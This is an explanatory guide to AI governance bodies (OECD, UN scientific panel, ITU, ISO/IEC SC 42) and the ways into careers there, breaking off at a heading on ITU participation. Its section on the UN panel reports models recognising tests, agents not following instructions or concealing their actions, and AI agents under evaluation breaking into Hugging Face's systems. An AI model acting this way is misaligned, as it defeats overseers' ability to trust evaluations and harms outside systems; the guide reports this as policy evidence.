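# AI governance careers in international organisations: the OECD, the UN, the ITU and standards bodies

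## Which international organisations work on AI, and what can they do?

Governments create international organisations, by treaty or a similar agreement, to work together. Several now work on artificial intelligence (AI). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based group of 38 mostly rich democracies, writes principles for AI and tracks national policies. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a new regular meeting where governments discuss it. Two UN agencies also run their own programmes, UNESCO (education, science and culture) on AI ethics and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) on technical standards. ISO and IEC, two standards organisations that governments neither founded nor run, share a committee on AI.

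These bodies produce definitions, principles, test methods and summaries of evidence, which governments and firms may or may not use. None of them can license an AI model, inspect a laboratory or fine a company.

### Who decides, and what a decision is worth

The intergovernmental bodies all divide the work in roughly the same way. Member states vote on decisions and the budget. The secretariat, the permanent staff, does research, writes drafts and organises meetings, but has no vote. Outside experts advise.

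Experts' independence varies between organisations. At the OECD, a committee of government delegates normally clears a staff report before publication. At the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, governments approve summaries line by line. The UN's AI panel is more independent. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, the secretariat provides logistical and other support when members ask for it but does not direct their scientific work, and the UN has no right to review or approve the findings.

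These bodies' outputs also differ in legal force. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. The ITU's constitution and its Radio Regulations, which allocate radio frequencies, are both treaties, but neither regulates AI. The Council of Europe, which is not one of the bodies above, produced the first treaty specifically about AI, the Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024.

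Soft law consists of principles or recommendations that governments endorse but no court enforces. A technical standard is an agreed written specification for how to build, test or manage something. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) classifies technical standards as soft law, along with codes of ethics and companies' voluntary commitments. That is fair in that standards are usually voluntary. But a law can require a standard, and a buyer can write one into a contract and send an auditor to check compliance, which is hard to do with a phrase like "inclusive growth".

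| Body | Who belongs | What it produces on AI | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | 38 member states; 44 members in GPAI when the two joined forces | AI Principles, policy database, reports | Soft law |
| UN General Assembly | 193 member states | Resolutions, the Global Dialogue | Soft law |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Annual report, thematic briefs | None: evidence only |
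| UNESCO | Nearly all UN member states | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, country assessments | Soft law |
| ITU | 194 member states, plus companies and universities | Technical standards, AI for Good summit | Standards are voluntary |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National standards bodies | Technical standards | Voluntary |

### The OECD

The OECD's main AI text is a Recommendation of its Council, where all the member states sit. The Council adopted the Recommendation, usually called the AI Principles, in May 2019 and revised it in May 2024. It does not legally bind the members, because under the OECD's founding convention only a "decision" does.

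The OECD Recommendation on AI has two parts. The first sets out five principles for AI systems and the people responsible for them: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights, fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The second makes five recommendations to governments, such as investing in research and preparing workers for change. Non-members can also sign up, and Argentina, Brazil, Singapore and the European Union have done so. The Recommendation's definition of an AI system is probably more widely used than any of its principles.

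Most of the day-to-day work happens below the Council:

- The Working Party on AI Governance is the room where government officials meet. They set priorities for the OECD's AI work and go over drafts.
- The OECD.AI Policy Observatory, which opened in 2020, is the unit and website that collect national AI strategies and laws. It also keeps a database of AI incidents, and the UN panel points to that database as one of two independent ones (the other is at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology).
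- ONE AI, the OECD Network of Experts on AI, brings in specialists from companies, universities, unions and civil society. They sit in expert groups on topics such as AI incidents, risk and accountability, and the longer-term future of AI. The groups can propose and draft, but they cannot adopt anything.

GPAI began separately from the OECD's AI work. Canada and France promoted the idea, and 15 founding members launched it in June 2020. The OECD hosted its secretariat from the beginning, while expert centres in Montreal and Paris supported its projects. As a result, two overlapping groups of governments, each with its own experts, worked on much the same subjects. In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, the members agreed to merge GPAI with the OECD's AI work as an "integrated partnership" under the GPAI name. Countries outside the OECD, including India, Brazil, Serbia and Senegal, participate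 on equal terms with OECD members. The merger does not give GPAI the power to make binding rules.

### The United Nations

The UN's current AI bodies grew out of a temporary one, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which the Secretary-General convened in 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue. Governments took up both ideas in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly created the two bodies by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325.

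The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, with no more than two of any one nationality. Their term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. At their first meeting, in March, they elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

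The General Assembly asked the panel for a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and allowed it to add shorter thematic briefs when members see a need. It also limited the panel to non-military AI, so the mandate excludes autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse.

#### The panel's first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. The members had about three months to prepare it, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. According to the UN's web page for the report, its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

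The warning stems from what the panel calls the evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is solid, it may be too late to act on it. Several of the panel's findings explain why the evidence comes slowly. The companies that build the most advanced models also design most of the safety tests for them, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Tests also become less useful as models improve. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%, which is too high for the test to distinguish a very good model from a better one. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour in tests harder to trust.

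The members say that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act towards goals with little supervision) will follow their instructions. Evidence is accumulating of cases where agents already do not.

Much of the rest is about how unevenly AI is distributed. The panel estimates that 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15% is in China. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. Citing the UN's trade and development body, the panel says that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Many of those countries depend on systems that they cannot build or inspect.

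Part of the panel's job is to record disagreement, as it does on employment. In the United States, employment has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while the effects in Danish data are close to zero. The panel takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions, and it declines to draw a general conclusion about jobs.

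They are least able to tell policymakers what works, which is what policymakers would most like to know. They counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to corporate codes, and found that hardly anyone measures the effects. They write that evidence of real-world effectiveness "remains thin", and one of their planned briefs is on that subject.

The report's neutral tone seems open to criticism. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel's definition of AI borrows from the OECD and the EU's AI Act but obscures the role of the people who design these systems. The wording partly supports him. The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system referred to "human-defined objectives", its 2023 revision refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", and the panel's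 version mentions no objectives. But Salvaggio also points out that the panel identifies design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm in the same report, so it had not overlooked the people who make AI.

The other, smaller reservation is that the panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, yet its members call a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists a promising option. They describe the existing venues, including the AI summits and the OECD partnership, as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". They may be right, but one would expect a UN panel to hold this view.

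In September the panel issued its first thematic brief, on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the accompanying statement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The incident showed that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

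#### The Global Dialogue, the digital office and UNESCO

The panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every UN member state can attend, along with companies, academics and civil society groups. The UN describes it as a place to share practices and help make national approaches compatible, and says it is not a regulatory or enforcement body.

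According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres used the first Dialogue to call for a global governance mechanism that would put safety first, especially children's safety, and participants asked for a move from abstract ethics to implementation. It is still undecided what they would implement. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, notes that governments and companies disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them. The panel's next annual report is due before the second Dialogue, which is planned for May 2027 in New York.

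Few staff support this work. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), led by Special Envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the panel's secretariat. The panel's first report lists 21 people in the secretariat: Gill and eight of his staff, three people at the United Nations University who helped with drafting and editing, and nine rapporteurs on loan from other parts of the UN system, including the ITU, UNESCO and the human rights office. The three at the university answer to the panel on content and to the university on administration, which is meant to keep the science independent. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder, provided money, and the secretariat says the panel could not have done its work without them.

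UNESCO's member states had already adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021, two years after the OECD adopted its principles. UNESCO has far more members than the OECD, and its Recommendation says more about topics such as culture, education and the environment, which the OECD treats briefly or leaves out. The Recommendation is also soft law. UNESCO's staff apply it through a "readiness assessment", a structured review of a country's laws, skills and infrastructure that they carry out with its government.

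### The ITU

The ITU is the UN agency for telecommunications, and its main work is writing standards. Its study groups, which include government delegates and engineers from companies and universities, write specifications called Recommendations. Those on AI cover topics such as machine learning in telecom networks and the handling of AI-generated video and images. Purely technical texts can go through a fast approval procedure in which companies take part alongside governments. Texts with policy or regulatory implications go through a slower procedure in which member states decide.

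The ITU's most visible AI work is AI for Good, a summit it has run since 2017. The summit is a showcase and meeting place where participants don't vote on anything. The 2026 edition took place in Geneva in the same week as the Global Dialogue and the WSIS Forum, an annual UN meeting on digital development. ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) reports over 12,000 participants from 177 countries for the summit and the forum combined.

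The Plenipotentiary Conference governs the ITU. It meets every four years and can amend the ITU's treaties and direct its work. At the 2022 conference in Bucharest, governments adopted Resolution 214, the ITU's first resolution on AI, which links the ITU's AI activities to its telecommunications mandate. The ITU Council, which oversees the ITU between conferences, has since reviewed the Secretary-General's progress report on the resolution.

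By the next conference, in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026, the resolution was in dispute, with six proposals to amend it. Anthony Rutkowski, a consultant writing beforehand in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, considered five of them modest: those from the African, Arab and European regional groups, from Australia, and from China, India and Viet Nam jointly. The sixth, from the United States, went much further. It would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", cut the references to shared concerns and barred the ITU from work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics. The United States had itself proposed the original resolution in 2022, with Canada and in parallel with European governments.

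The outcome is only partly public. The ITU's *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements* page announces that governments reached consensus on AI. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that the ITU is to advance AI standards for security and interoperability (making different systems work together) and build technical expertise in developing countries. Of the 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the conference's official record of decisions. But only authorised users can read the provisional text, so outsiders cannot yet check whether any of the American wording survived. The announced priorities do not settle this, because they are technical and would fit a resolution with or without the ban on governance work.

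### ISO, IEC and the committee for AI standards

Much AI standards work happens outside the UN system, in a committee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a joint technical committee for information technology, JTC 1. SC 42, created in 2017, is its subcommittee for AI.

SC 42 differs from the ITU in who votes. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as the British Standards Institution for the United Kingdom, DIN for Germany and the American National Standards Institute for the United States. These three are private or independent organisations with a public role, and they represent their country's industry, researchers and consumers as well as its officials. Some other national bodies, such as China's, are part of the state. Still, in many countries a company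 goes to its national standards body to influence an SC 42 standard and to a ministry to influence the government's position at the ITU.

Standards on all subjects follow the same path. A national body or the committee proposes a project, the members vote on whether to start, and a working group of experts writes a draft. National bodies then send comments, which the group has to work through. At the main ballot, a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

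SC 42 has used this process to produce a standard vocabulary for AI (ISO/IEC 22989), guidance on managing AI risk (ISO/IEC 23894) and, in December 2023, ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate covers the company's procedures, such as whether it assesses risks and assigns responsibility for them, but not whether any particular model is safe.

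## How do people get staff jobs in these organisations?

The OECD, the UN and the ITU hire much as a civil service does. They publish a vacancy, set fixed conditions on degree, experience and nationality, and then test and interview the people who meet them. The careers service at the University of Cambridge (2025) warns students that international organisations make no exceptions to their requirements and screen out early anyone who misses one.

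### One OECD vacancy

The OECD's *Junior Policy Analysts* call, for example, which closed on 31 August 2025, was for people to support nearly all of its AI work: the AI Policy Observatory, GPAI, the Working Party on AI Governance and ONE AI.

Analysts spend about half their time on research and drafting. They follow national AI laws, study topics such as incident reporting and accountability, help with country reviews, write parts of reports and maintain policy databases. They spend the other half planning meetings of government delegates and outside experts, preparing the papers and slides, and keeping in touch with national contact points.

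The OECD wanted an advanced degree in law, economics, computer science or a related subject, and at least two years of experience in policy analysis, with in-depth knowledge of digital policy and AI regulation. Technical applicants would probably find the experience requirement harder to meet than the degree requirement, because two years of writing software would not obviously count as policy analysis.

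Applicants had to be fluent in English or French, know some of the other and commit to reaching a good working level in it. The London School of Economics page *Careers in international organisations* lists fluency in both languages as an OECD requirement, which would put off people the OECD was willing to consider. The vacancy notice is a safer guide than a university page.

The call was open to nationals of OECD or GPAI member countries. Including GPAI members widened eligibility considerably, so citizens of India, Brazil and Senegal could apply, though Chinese citizens could not.

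Pay started at €5,902 a month (about €70,800 a year), free of French income tax, plus allowances for eligible staff. The OECD could appoint people one grade lower and keep good candidates in a pool for similar jobs. Selection could include a recorded video interview, a work-based test and a panel interview. According to LSE, the OECD's hiring process takes four to six months.

### Similar posts at the UN and the ITU

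The UN's AI policy posts are scattered across its offices, and the titles often hide them.

The closest match to the OECD job is the UN ODET's *JPO in Programme Management (Digital Cooperation & Technology)*, a two-year post in New York that Germany's employment agency advertised for 2026. A Junior Professional Officer (JPO) is an early-career staff member whose salary a sponsoring government pays. The officer would research digital issues, draft speeches and background papers, and support the follow-up to the Global Digital Compact. ODET requires a master's degree and two years' experience in international relations, public diplomacy or public relations. Experience with digital technology is only "highly desirable", so ODET seems willing to teach the subject to someone who already understands diplomacy, whereas the OECD wanted AI policy specialists.

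The UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) is hiring for a more senior job. Its *Political Affairs Officer* will join a unit in New York that advises on military AI and autonomous weapons, which are outside the UN scientific panel's remit. Applications close on 1 October 2026. The post is at P-4, a middle grade on the UN's professional scale, and requires seven years' relevant experience, including four on science and technology in international security, and a record of supporting meetings of governments. The job site UN Talent estimates the pay at $160,000 to $206,000 a year, including an adjustment for New York that adds about 76% to the base salary.

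The nearest equivalent at the ITU was a four-month contract for a *Coordination Consultant*, who was to help prepare the Global Dialogue of July 2026 by drafting the agenda, arranging consultations and writing briefing notes. The contract paid 8,000 Swiss francs a month, and the ITU asked for at least eight years' experience.

Other recent posts were narrower or less secure. UN ODET's *Programme Management Officer (Head of the AI Governance for Humanity Lab)* (2025) was a P-4 post running the lab in Valencia. UNICRI's *Associate Programme Officer (Artificial Intelligence and Combating Child Exploitation)* (2025) was a junior post in The Hague with the UN's crime research institute. UNDP's *Advisor on AI for Development*, which closed in March 2026, was a short-term remote job tracking AI trends for the UN's development programme.

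### The ways in

The table draws mainly on the Cambridge and LSE guides. Details change from year to year.

| Way in | Who is eligible | Length | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN internship | Students in their final year, or graduates within a year of finishing | 2–6 months | Usually the intern; some offices give a stipend |
| OECD internship | Mainly master's students | 1–6 months | The OECD: €1,000 a month |
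| OECD Young Associates Programme | Final-year bachelor's students | 2 years | The OECD |
| UN Young Professionals Programme (YPP) | Under 32, with a bachelor's degree and a nationality on that year's list | Up to 3 years on a waiting list, then a temporary or permanent job | The UN |
| JPO | Usually under 32, with a master's degree and two years' experience | 2–3 years | A sponsoring government |
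| UN Volunteers | Adults; separate streams by age and experience | 6–24 months | The UN, through a living allowance |
| Consultancy | Varies with the contract | Usually months rather than years | The organisation, without staff status |
| Secondment | Government employees | By agreement | The home government or the organisation |
| Direct hire | Usually a master's degree and at least two years' experience | Often 1–3 years at first, renewable | The organisation |

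The Young Professionals Programme (YPP) is the UN's own entry route for graduates, which it uses to recruit from countries with few or no nationals on its staff. Candidates sit an exam in a subject area. Those who pass go on a roster for three years, and the UN hires them only if a suitable vacancy comes up. Those who get a post start at P-2, the usual entry grade for professionals, and have good prospects of staying. Because so many posts have been abolished, people on the roster are presumably less likely to get a job than they used to be.

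The JPO route avoids part of that problem because a government provides the money, but it exists only if a government chooses to sponsor it. Germany advertises posts across the system, including the OECD's JPO for 2026 in the Secretary-General's office, which is a general policy job rather than an AI one. Britain has not sponsored any JPOs recently, according to the University of Cambridge. Some governments also pay for candidates from developing countries. Germany's posts run for two years, with a possible third if funding is available and the officer has done well. After that, the officer has to compete for a regular post.

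Consultancies are the easiest contracts for an organisation to create and end. Cambridge's advisers say "consultant" is UN jargon for a short-term contractor, who need not be a senior expert. The work can also be further from policy than the title suggests. For example, ITU's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Robotics Programme Consultant* works for six months, at 5,500 francs a month, on webinars, a youth robotics contest and start-up competitions for AI for Good.

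In a secondment, a government lends one of its employees to an organisation. The U.S. Department of State's *International organizations need your experience* describes two arrangements for eligible federal employees, a "detail" and a "transfer". An employee on detail stays on the home agency's payroll, while one who transfers moves to the organisation's payroll with a right to return. The department may also lobby for American citizens who have applied for a post in the ordinary way. Secondment may therefore give someone already in a ministry's digital policy team a better route than any graduate scheme. UN bodies also lend staff to one another, as they did for the scientific panel.

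Outsiders can apply for staff jobs directly, but they compete with people who already work there. In *6 mid-career paths to Multilateral Diplomacy*, Stokes (2026), a former British ambassador who served at the UN, names competition from permanent staff and geographic quotas as the main obstacles. UNODA's requirement that candidates have supported intergovernmental meetings shows the advantage insiders have, since few people outside a secretariat or a foreign ministry have done so. Stokes adds that these organisations still recruit many professionals from outside.

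The UN Joint Inspection Unit's *Review of Staff Recruitment Policies and Practices* (2026) examined hiring in 28 organisations and found that it was slow, with recurring bureaucratic bottlenecks and too little transparency.

### Who is shut out

Nationality rules exclude the most people, and they affect some countries more than others. The UNODA vacancy lists the countries with too few nationals in the UN Secretariat as of May 2026. The list includes the United States, China, Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, but not Britain, France, Germany, India or Nigeria. UNODA merely encourages people from the listed countries to apply, whereas the YPP accepts only people from countries on a similar list, which changes each year. A 27-year-old German who cannot take the YPP exam can still apply for a JPO post. A British applicant of the same age probably has neither option, which leaves internships,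 consultancies and open competition.

Age limits matter most for people who change career. Someone who leaves a technology company at 35 is too old for the YPP and most JPO schemes. Other UN and ITU posts often require seven or eight years of policy or diplomatic experience, which a software engineer is unlikely to have. The OECD's junior analyst call had no age limit below the retirement age of 67, so it may suit career changers better if they have done two years of policy work.

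Unpaid work excludes people without savings. The United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence Intern* position is unpaid and lasts three months, with a possible extension. The intern or a sponsoring institution must cover travel, visas, housing and living costs. Remote work is possible, which reduces these costs but also limits the contacts that make an internship worth having. Other international organisations do pay interns. The International Labour Organization, itself a UN agency in Geneva, pays them 2,450 Swiss francs a month, according to LSE.

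### Fewer posts and less money

This hiring is happening while the UN shrinks. In September 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed cutting the UN's regular budget for 2026 by 15.1% and its posts by 18.8% (UN News, *United Nations revises 2026 regular budget proposal*). The staff union counted 2,681 posts that the plan would cut, more than half of them already vacant (IPS, *UN Restructuring May Result in Over 2,600 Staff Reductions in the Secretariat*, 2025).

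On 30 December, the General Assembly adopted a 2026 budget of $3.45 billion, down about 7% from $3.72 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UN approves sharp cuts in 2026 budget amid financial turmoil* (2025). The cut in money was about half of what Guterres had proposed, but the cut in posts was at least as large. In UN News' *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2025), the UN's controller, who runs its finances, said 2,900 positions were being abolished and more than 1,000 staff departures were already settled.

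Guterres has since said that the effect on staff was much smaller than people might imagine, because of voluntary departures and reassignments. Applicants still have fewer openings, because vacant posts were abolished and reassigned staff fill some of the others.

For 2027 the UN Secretary-General has proposed a further, much smaller cut of $40.8 million, or 1.2%, to about $3.3 billion. (A 1.2% cut from $3.45 billion would leave $3.41 billion, so the UN must be using a different base.) Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026) reports that he also wants to downgrade 14 senior positions and move more posts to cheaper cities, especially Nairobi. By his count, the Secretariat has already lost 3,116 regular-budget posts. Member states still have to negotiate the 2027 proposal.

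A UN office can have a post in its approved budget and still be unable to fill it, because member states may not have paid their dues. In July 2026 the UN controller warned that cash for the regular budget would run out after August unless more dues arrived (Xinhua, *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix*, 2026). The United States paid $827 million in September and still owed roughly $4.2 billion, including peacekeeping dues. Navarro (2026), in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*, argues, it seems rightly, that hiring freezes and emergency borrowing are signs of insolvency, not reform.

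The US government wants deeper cuts, but its accounts of them differ. In July its ambassador told Congress that the administration had "eliminated 4,000 headquarters bureaucrats", according to IANS's *US defends sweeping UN overhaul under 'America First'* (2026). Two months later, in IANS's *US seeks $1 billion UN budget cut, 4,000 posts* (2026), a State Department spokesman said 4,000 positions "could be cut" and called the changes work in progress. The second account fits better with the UN's own count.

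None of these figures covers the OECD, which is outside the UN, or the ITU, which has its own budget. The OECD is funded by its members' contributions, with voluntary grants for particular projects. ITU member states choose how many units of contribution to pay, and companies pay to join. Both organisations could still face cuts, because many of the same governments fund them and the UN. Finance officials expect revenue across the UN system, including its agencies, to fall by about 21% between 2024 and 2027, according to *51st Session of the High Level Committee on Management*, a report by FICSA, a federation of UN staff associations. They expect the sharpest falls in humanitarian aid and peace operations, which don't include AI policy.

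### Are there more AI jobs?

The vacancies give little sign of a boom in AI jobs, even though there is more AI work. ODET dates from January 2025, and the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue are newer still.

Hiring in general has fallen. Devex's *UN job postings are down 43%. Where are the remaining opportunities?* compared UN vacancies posted on Devex in the months after the US froze foreign aid in January 2025 with those from the same period of 2024. Full-time staff positions fell by more than 44% and long-term consulting by nearly 67%, and short-term contracts came to make up most of the remaining vacancies. Devex is a site for development professionals, so aid agencies account for a large share of these vacancies, and the fall at an office like ODET may have been smaller.

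Small samples of vacancies support this. Of the first 24 openings in the United Nations (2026) jobs feed on 23 June, none had AI in the title, ten were consultancies and four were internships. There could easily have been AI posts later in the feed. Titles are also an unreliable guide, since the disarmament post involves autonomous weapons but is titled "Political Affairs Officer".

Of eight staff posts that the ITU advertised between late 2025 and 2026, none had AI in the title. They included *Cybersecurity Data and Policy Officer*, *Junior Internal Auditor* and *Senior Social Media Officer*. The AI posts found were consultancies: the ones for the Global Dialogue and AI for Good, and an *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transformation Consultant*, who works from home for eight months on a project for Pakistan. Eight posts are too few to prove a policy, but they suggest that the ITU is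 meeting new demand for AI work with temporary contracts. The UN similarly used borrowed staff and donors' money for its scientific panel.

A search for "AI" in job titles also turns up jobs that involve building tools for the organisation's own use rather than governance. UNOPS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Engineer* (2025), for instance, supports data and analytics projects at the UN human rights office. This kind of work seems to be growing. UN organisations ran more than 700 AI pilot projects in 2024 and 2025, according to Devex's *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises*.

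The OECD's *AI Solutions Architect* job, advertised in August 2026, mostly involves finding tasks that AI could speed up, building prototypes and choosing suitable software for the OECD's own departments. It is the easiest of these jobs to mistake for a governance role, and its duties do include representing the OECD in international AI forums. Applicants need Python and experience with a leading AI platform, and the OECD accepts practical experience in place of a degree. The three-year contract is renewable and pays €6,838 a month, over €900 more than the junior analysts' starting pay. For an engineer with no policy background, this may be the more realistic way into the OECD, but only nationals of OECD countries can apply.

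## How can people take part without joining the staff?

People employed elsewhere do much of the AI work in international organisations. Professors assess evidence, company engineers write standards, and civil servants negotiate and vote.

| Route | Who chooses the person | Who pays | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | Unpaid | Three-year term, with bursts of heavy work |
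| ONE AI expert group | The group's co-chairs, usually after a nomination | Unpaid | At least 2.5 hours a month |
| ISO/IEC standards | A national standards body | Usually the employer | From occasional meetings to a full-time job |
| ITU standards | An organisation that belongs to the ITU | The employer, which also pays a membership fee | Varies |
| Government delegate | A government | The government | Usually part of a full-time job |
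| Policy nonprofit | The nonprofit | The nonprofit | Full-time job |

### The UN scientific panel

The UN filled its scientific panel through an open call in autumn 2025. Candidates submitted an online form and a CV of up to three pages. The UN says more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places, so about 1.5% succeeded.

The criteria in the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* were outstanding expertise in AI or a related field (such as ethics, international law or the economic effects of AI), an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres said that the ITU, ODET and UNESCO had independently reviewed the candidates. He recommended 40 names to the General Assembly, which appointed them in February 2026.

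Governments had set further conditions in the resolution that created the panel, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). They barred UN employees, limited the panel to two members per nationality and two per employer, and asked for "due consideration" of candidates nominated by member states. Some countries also screened their own applicants. The University of Setif's *Call for Applications* told Algerian researchers to submit their files for national validation before applying to the UN.

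The limit on nationalities makes the chances of being selected very uneven. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members, and American researchers probably faced far more competition for their two places than most. The limit applies to nationality rather than residence, so Alvitta Ottley, who teaches computer science in St. Louis, Missouri, is the member from Saint Kitts and Nevis.

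The biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* show that the successful candidates were well established. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, has published 23 books and is an authority on children's rights online. Bilal Mateen trained as a physician, has led a portfolio of more than $250 million in digital health and AI, and is chief AI officer at PATH, a global health organisation. Even the assistant professors tend to be well advanced in their careers. Adji Bousso Dieng, for example, leads her own lab at Princeton.

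A seat on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI therefore comes after an established career and isn't a realistic way to start one. The current terms run until February 2029, though the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027. Specialists have a better chance of contributing from outside, because the panel may consult external experts informally and plans consultations with the scientific community.

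Members promise to take a substantial part in meetings, drafting and reviewing. There were 60 or more online meetings before the first report, or nearly five a week, though presumably few members attended them all. The work is unpaid, so it is easier for a professor with a permanent post than for someone who bills by the hour.

Members have the legal status of UN "experts on mission", which means they promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. They must also disclose financial, professional and personal interests. Doubts about their independence remain:

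- Four members work mainly for big American technology companies, as Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The four employers appear to be Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce.
- When the General Assembly made the appointments, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.
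- A critique in Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* argues that the panel's documents do not address independence from industry or from states at all. That goes too far, given the disclosure rule. But the General Assembly did not require the UN to publish what members disclose, so outsiders may have little to check.

### ONE AI's expert groups

ONE AI demands much less of its members. Under the OECD's terms of reference (2024), each OECD government can nominate up to two members per expert group. Four recognised bodies representing business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community can also nominate people. The group's co-chairs then decide whom to invite.

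The co-chairs or the secretariat can also approach a specialist directly when a group lacks particular expertise. Catelijne Muller of the Dutch nonprofit ALLAI joined by invitation when the network had 88 members, according to ALLAI's *Catelijne Muller becomes member of OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE.AI)*. The terms of reference do not provide for an open call, so a candidate needs a ministry, one of the four bodies or someone at the OECD to already know their work.

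Each group meets online for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks. The OECD expects experts to spend at least 2.5 hours a month, including preparation. It does not pay them and normally does not cover their travel.

Places in ONE AI last a year. The secretariat records attendance, and the co-chairs consider it when they decide on renewals. A place usually goes with a professional role, so experts must report a change of job, and the body that nominated them may then replace them. This makes ONE AI less useful to people between jobs, even though they might have the most time for it.

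### Writing standards

James Gealy, head of standardisation at the nonprofit SaferAI, came to AI from outside the field. According to the OECD's *James Gealy*, he spent fifteen years in the American and European space industries, where he trained satellite operators and worked on testing and launching spacecraft that resupply the International Space Station. Someone with a similar background would go through roughly these steps:

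1. **Join a national committee.** The applicant contacts the standards body in the country where they live. Danish Standards' *Communicating how to become a member of the ISO work* recommends this as the simplest and quickest way in. The alternative is to go through an organisation with a formal link to the committee, called a liaison.
2. **Get nominated.** The national body registers the person as an expert, who then receives the documents and meeting invitations and can comment on drafts.
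3. **Write in a working group.** Experts propose wording and argue over it, and some take responsibility for a whole document. Gealy edits ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, according to the AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. It covers benchmarking and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) for advanced language models.
4. **Take the draft through the ballot.** If the national bodies approve the draft, ISO and IEC publish it. Individual experts have no vote of their own in this ballot, but they can influence their country's vote through the national committee.

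Admission rules vary by country. The Standards Council of Canada's *MC/ISO/IEC JTC 1* invites qualified individuals to apply online. Standards New Zealand says an independent board approves each committee member. People whose country is outside ISO cannot use the national route, but ISO's *Shape the future of International Standards* suggests they ask about other ways to take part.

Joining a national committee can also lead to European work. Members of Luxembourg's AI committee have access to both SC 42 and JTC 21, the AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, according to ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). Gealy co-leads JTC 21's project on AI risk management, which may have more practical effect than his ISO/IEC document. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*, the European Commission requested it to support Article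 9 of the EU's AI Act, which requires risk management for high-risk AI systems. The draft describes how a provider should identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and monitor whether the controls work (StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*).

#### Taking part through the ITU

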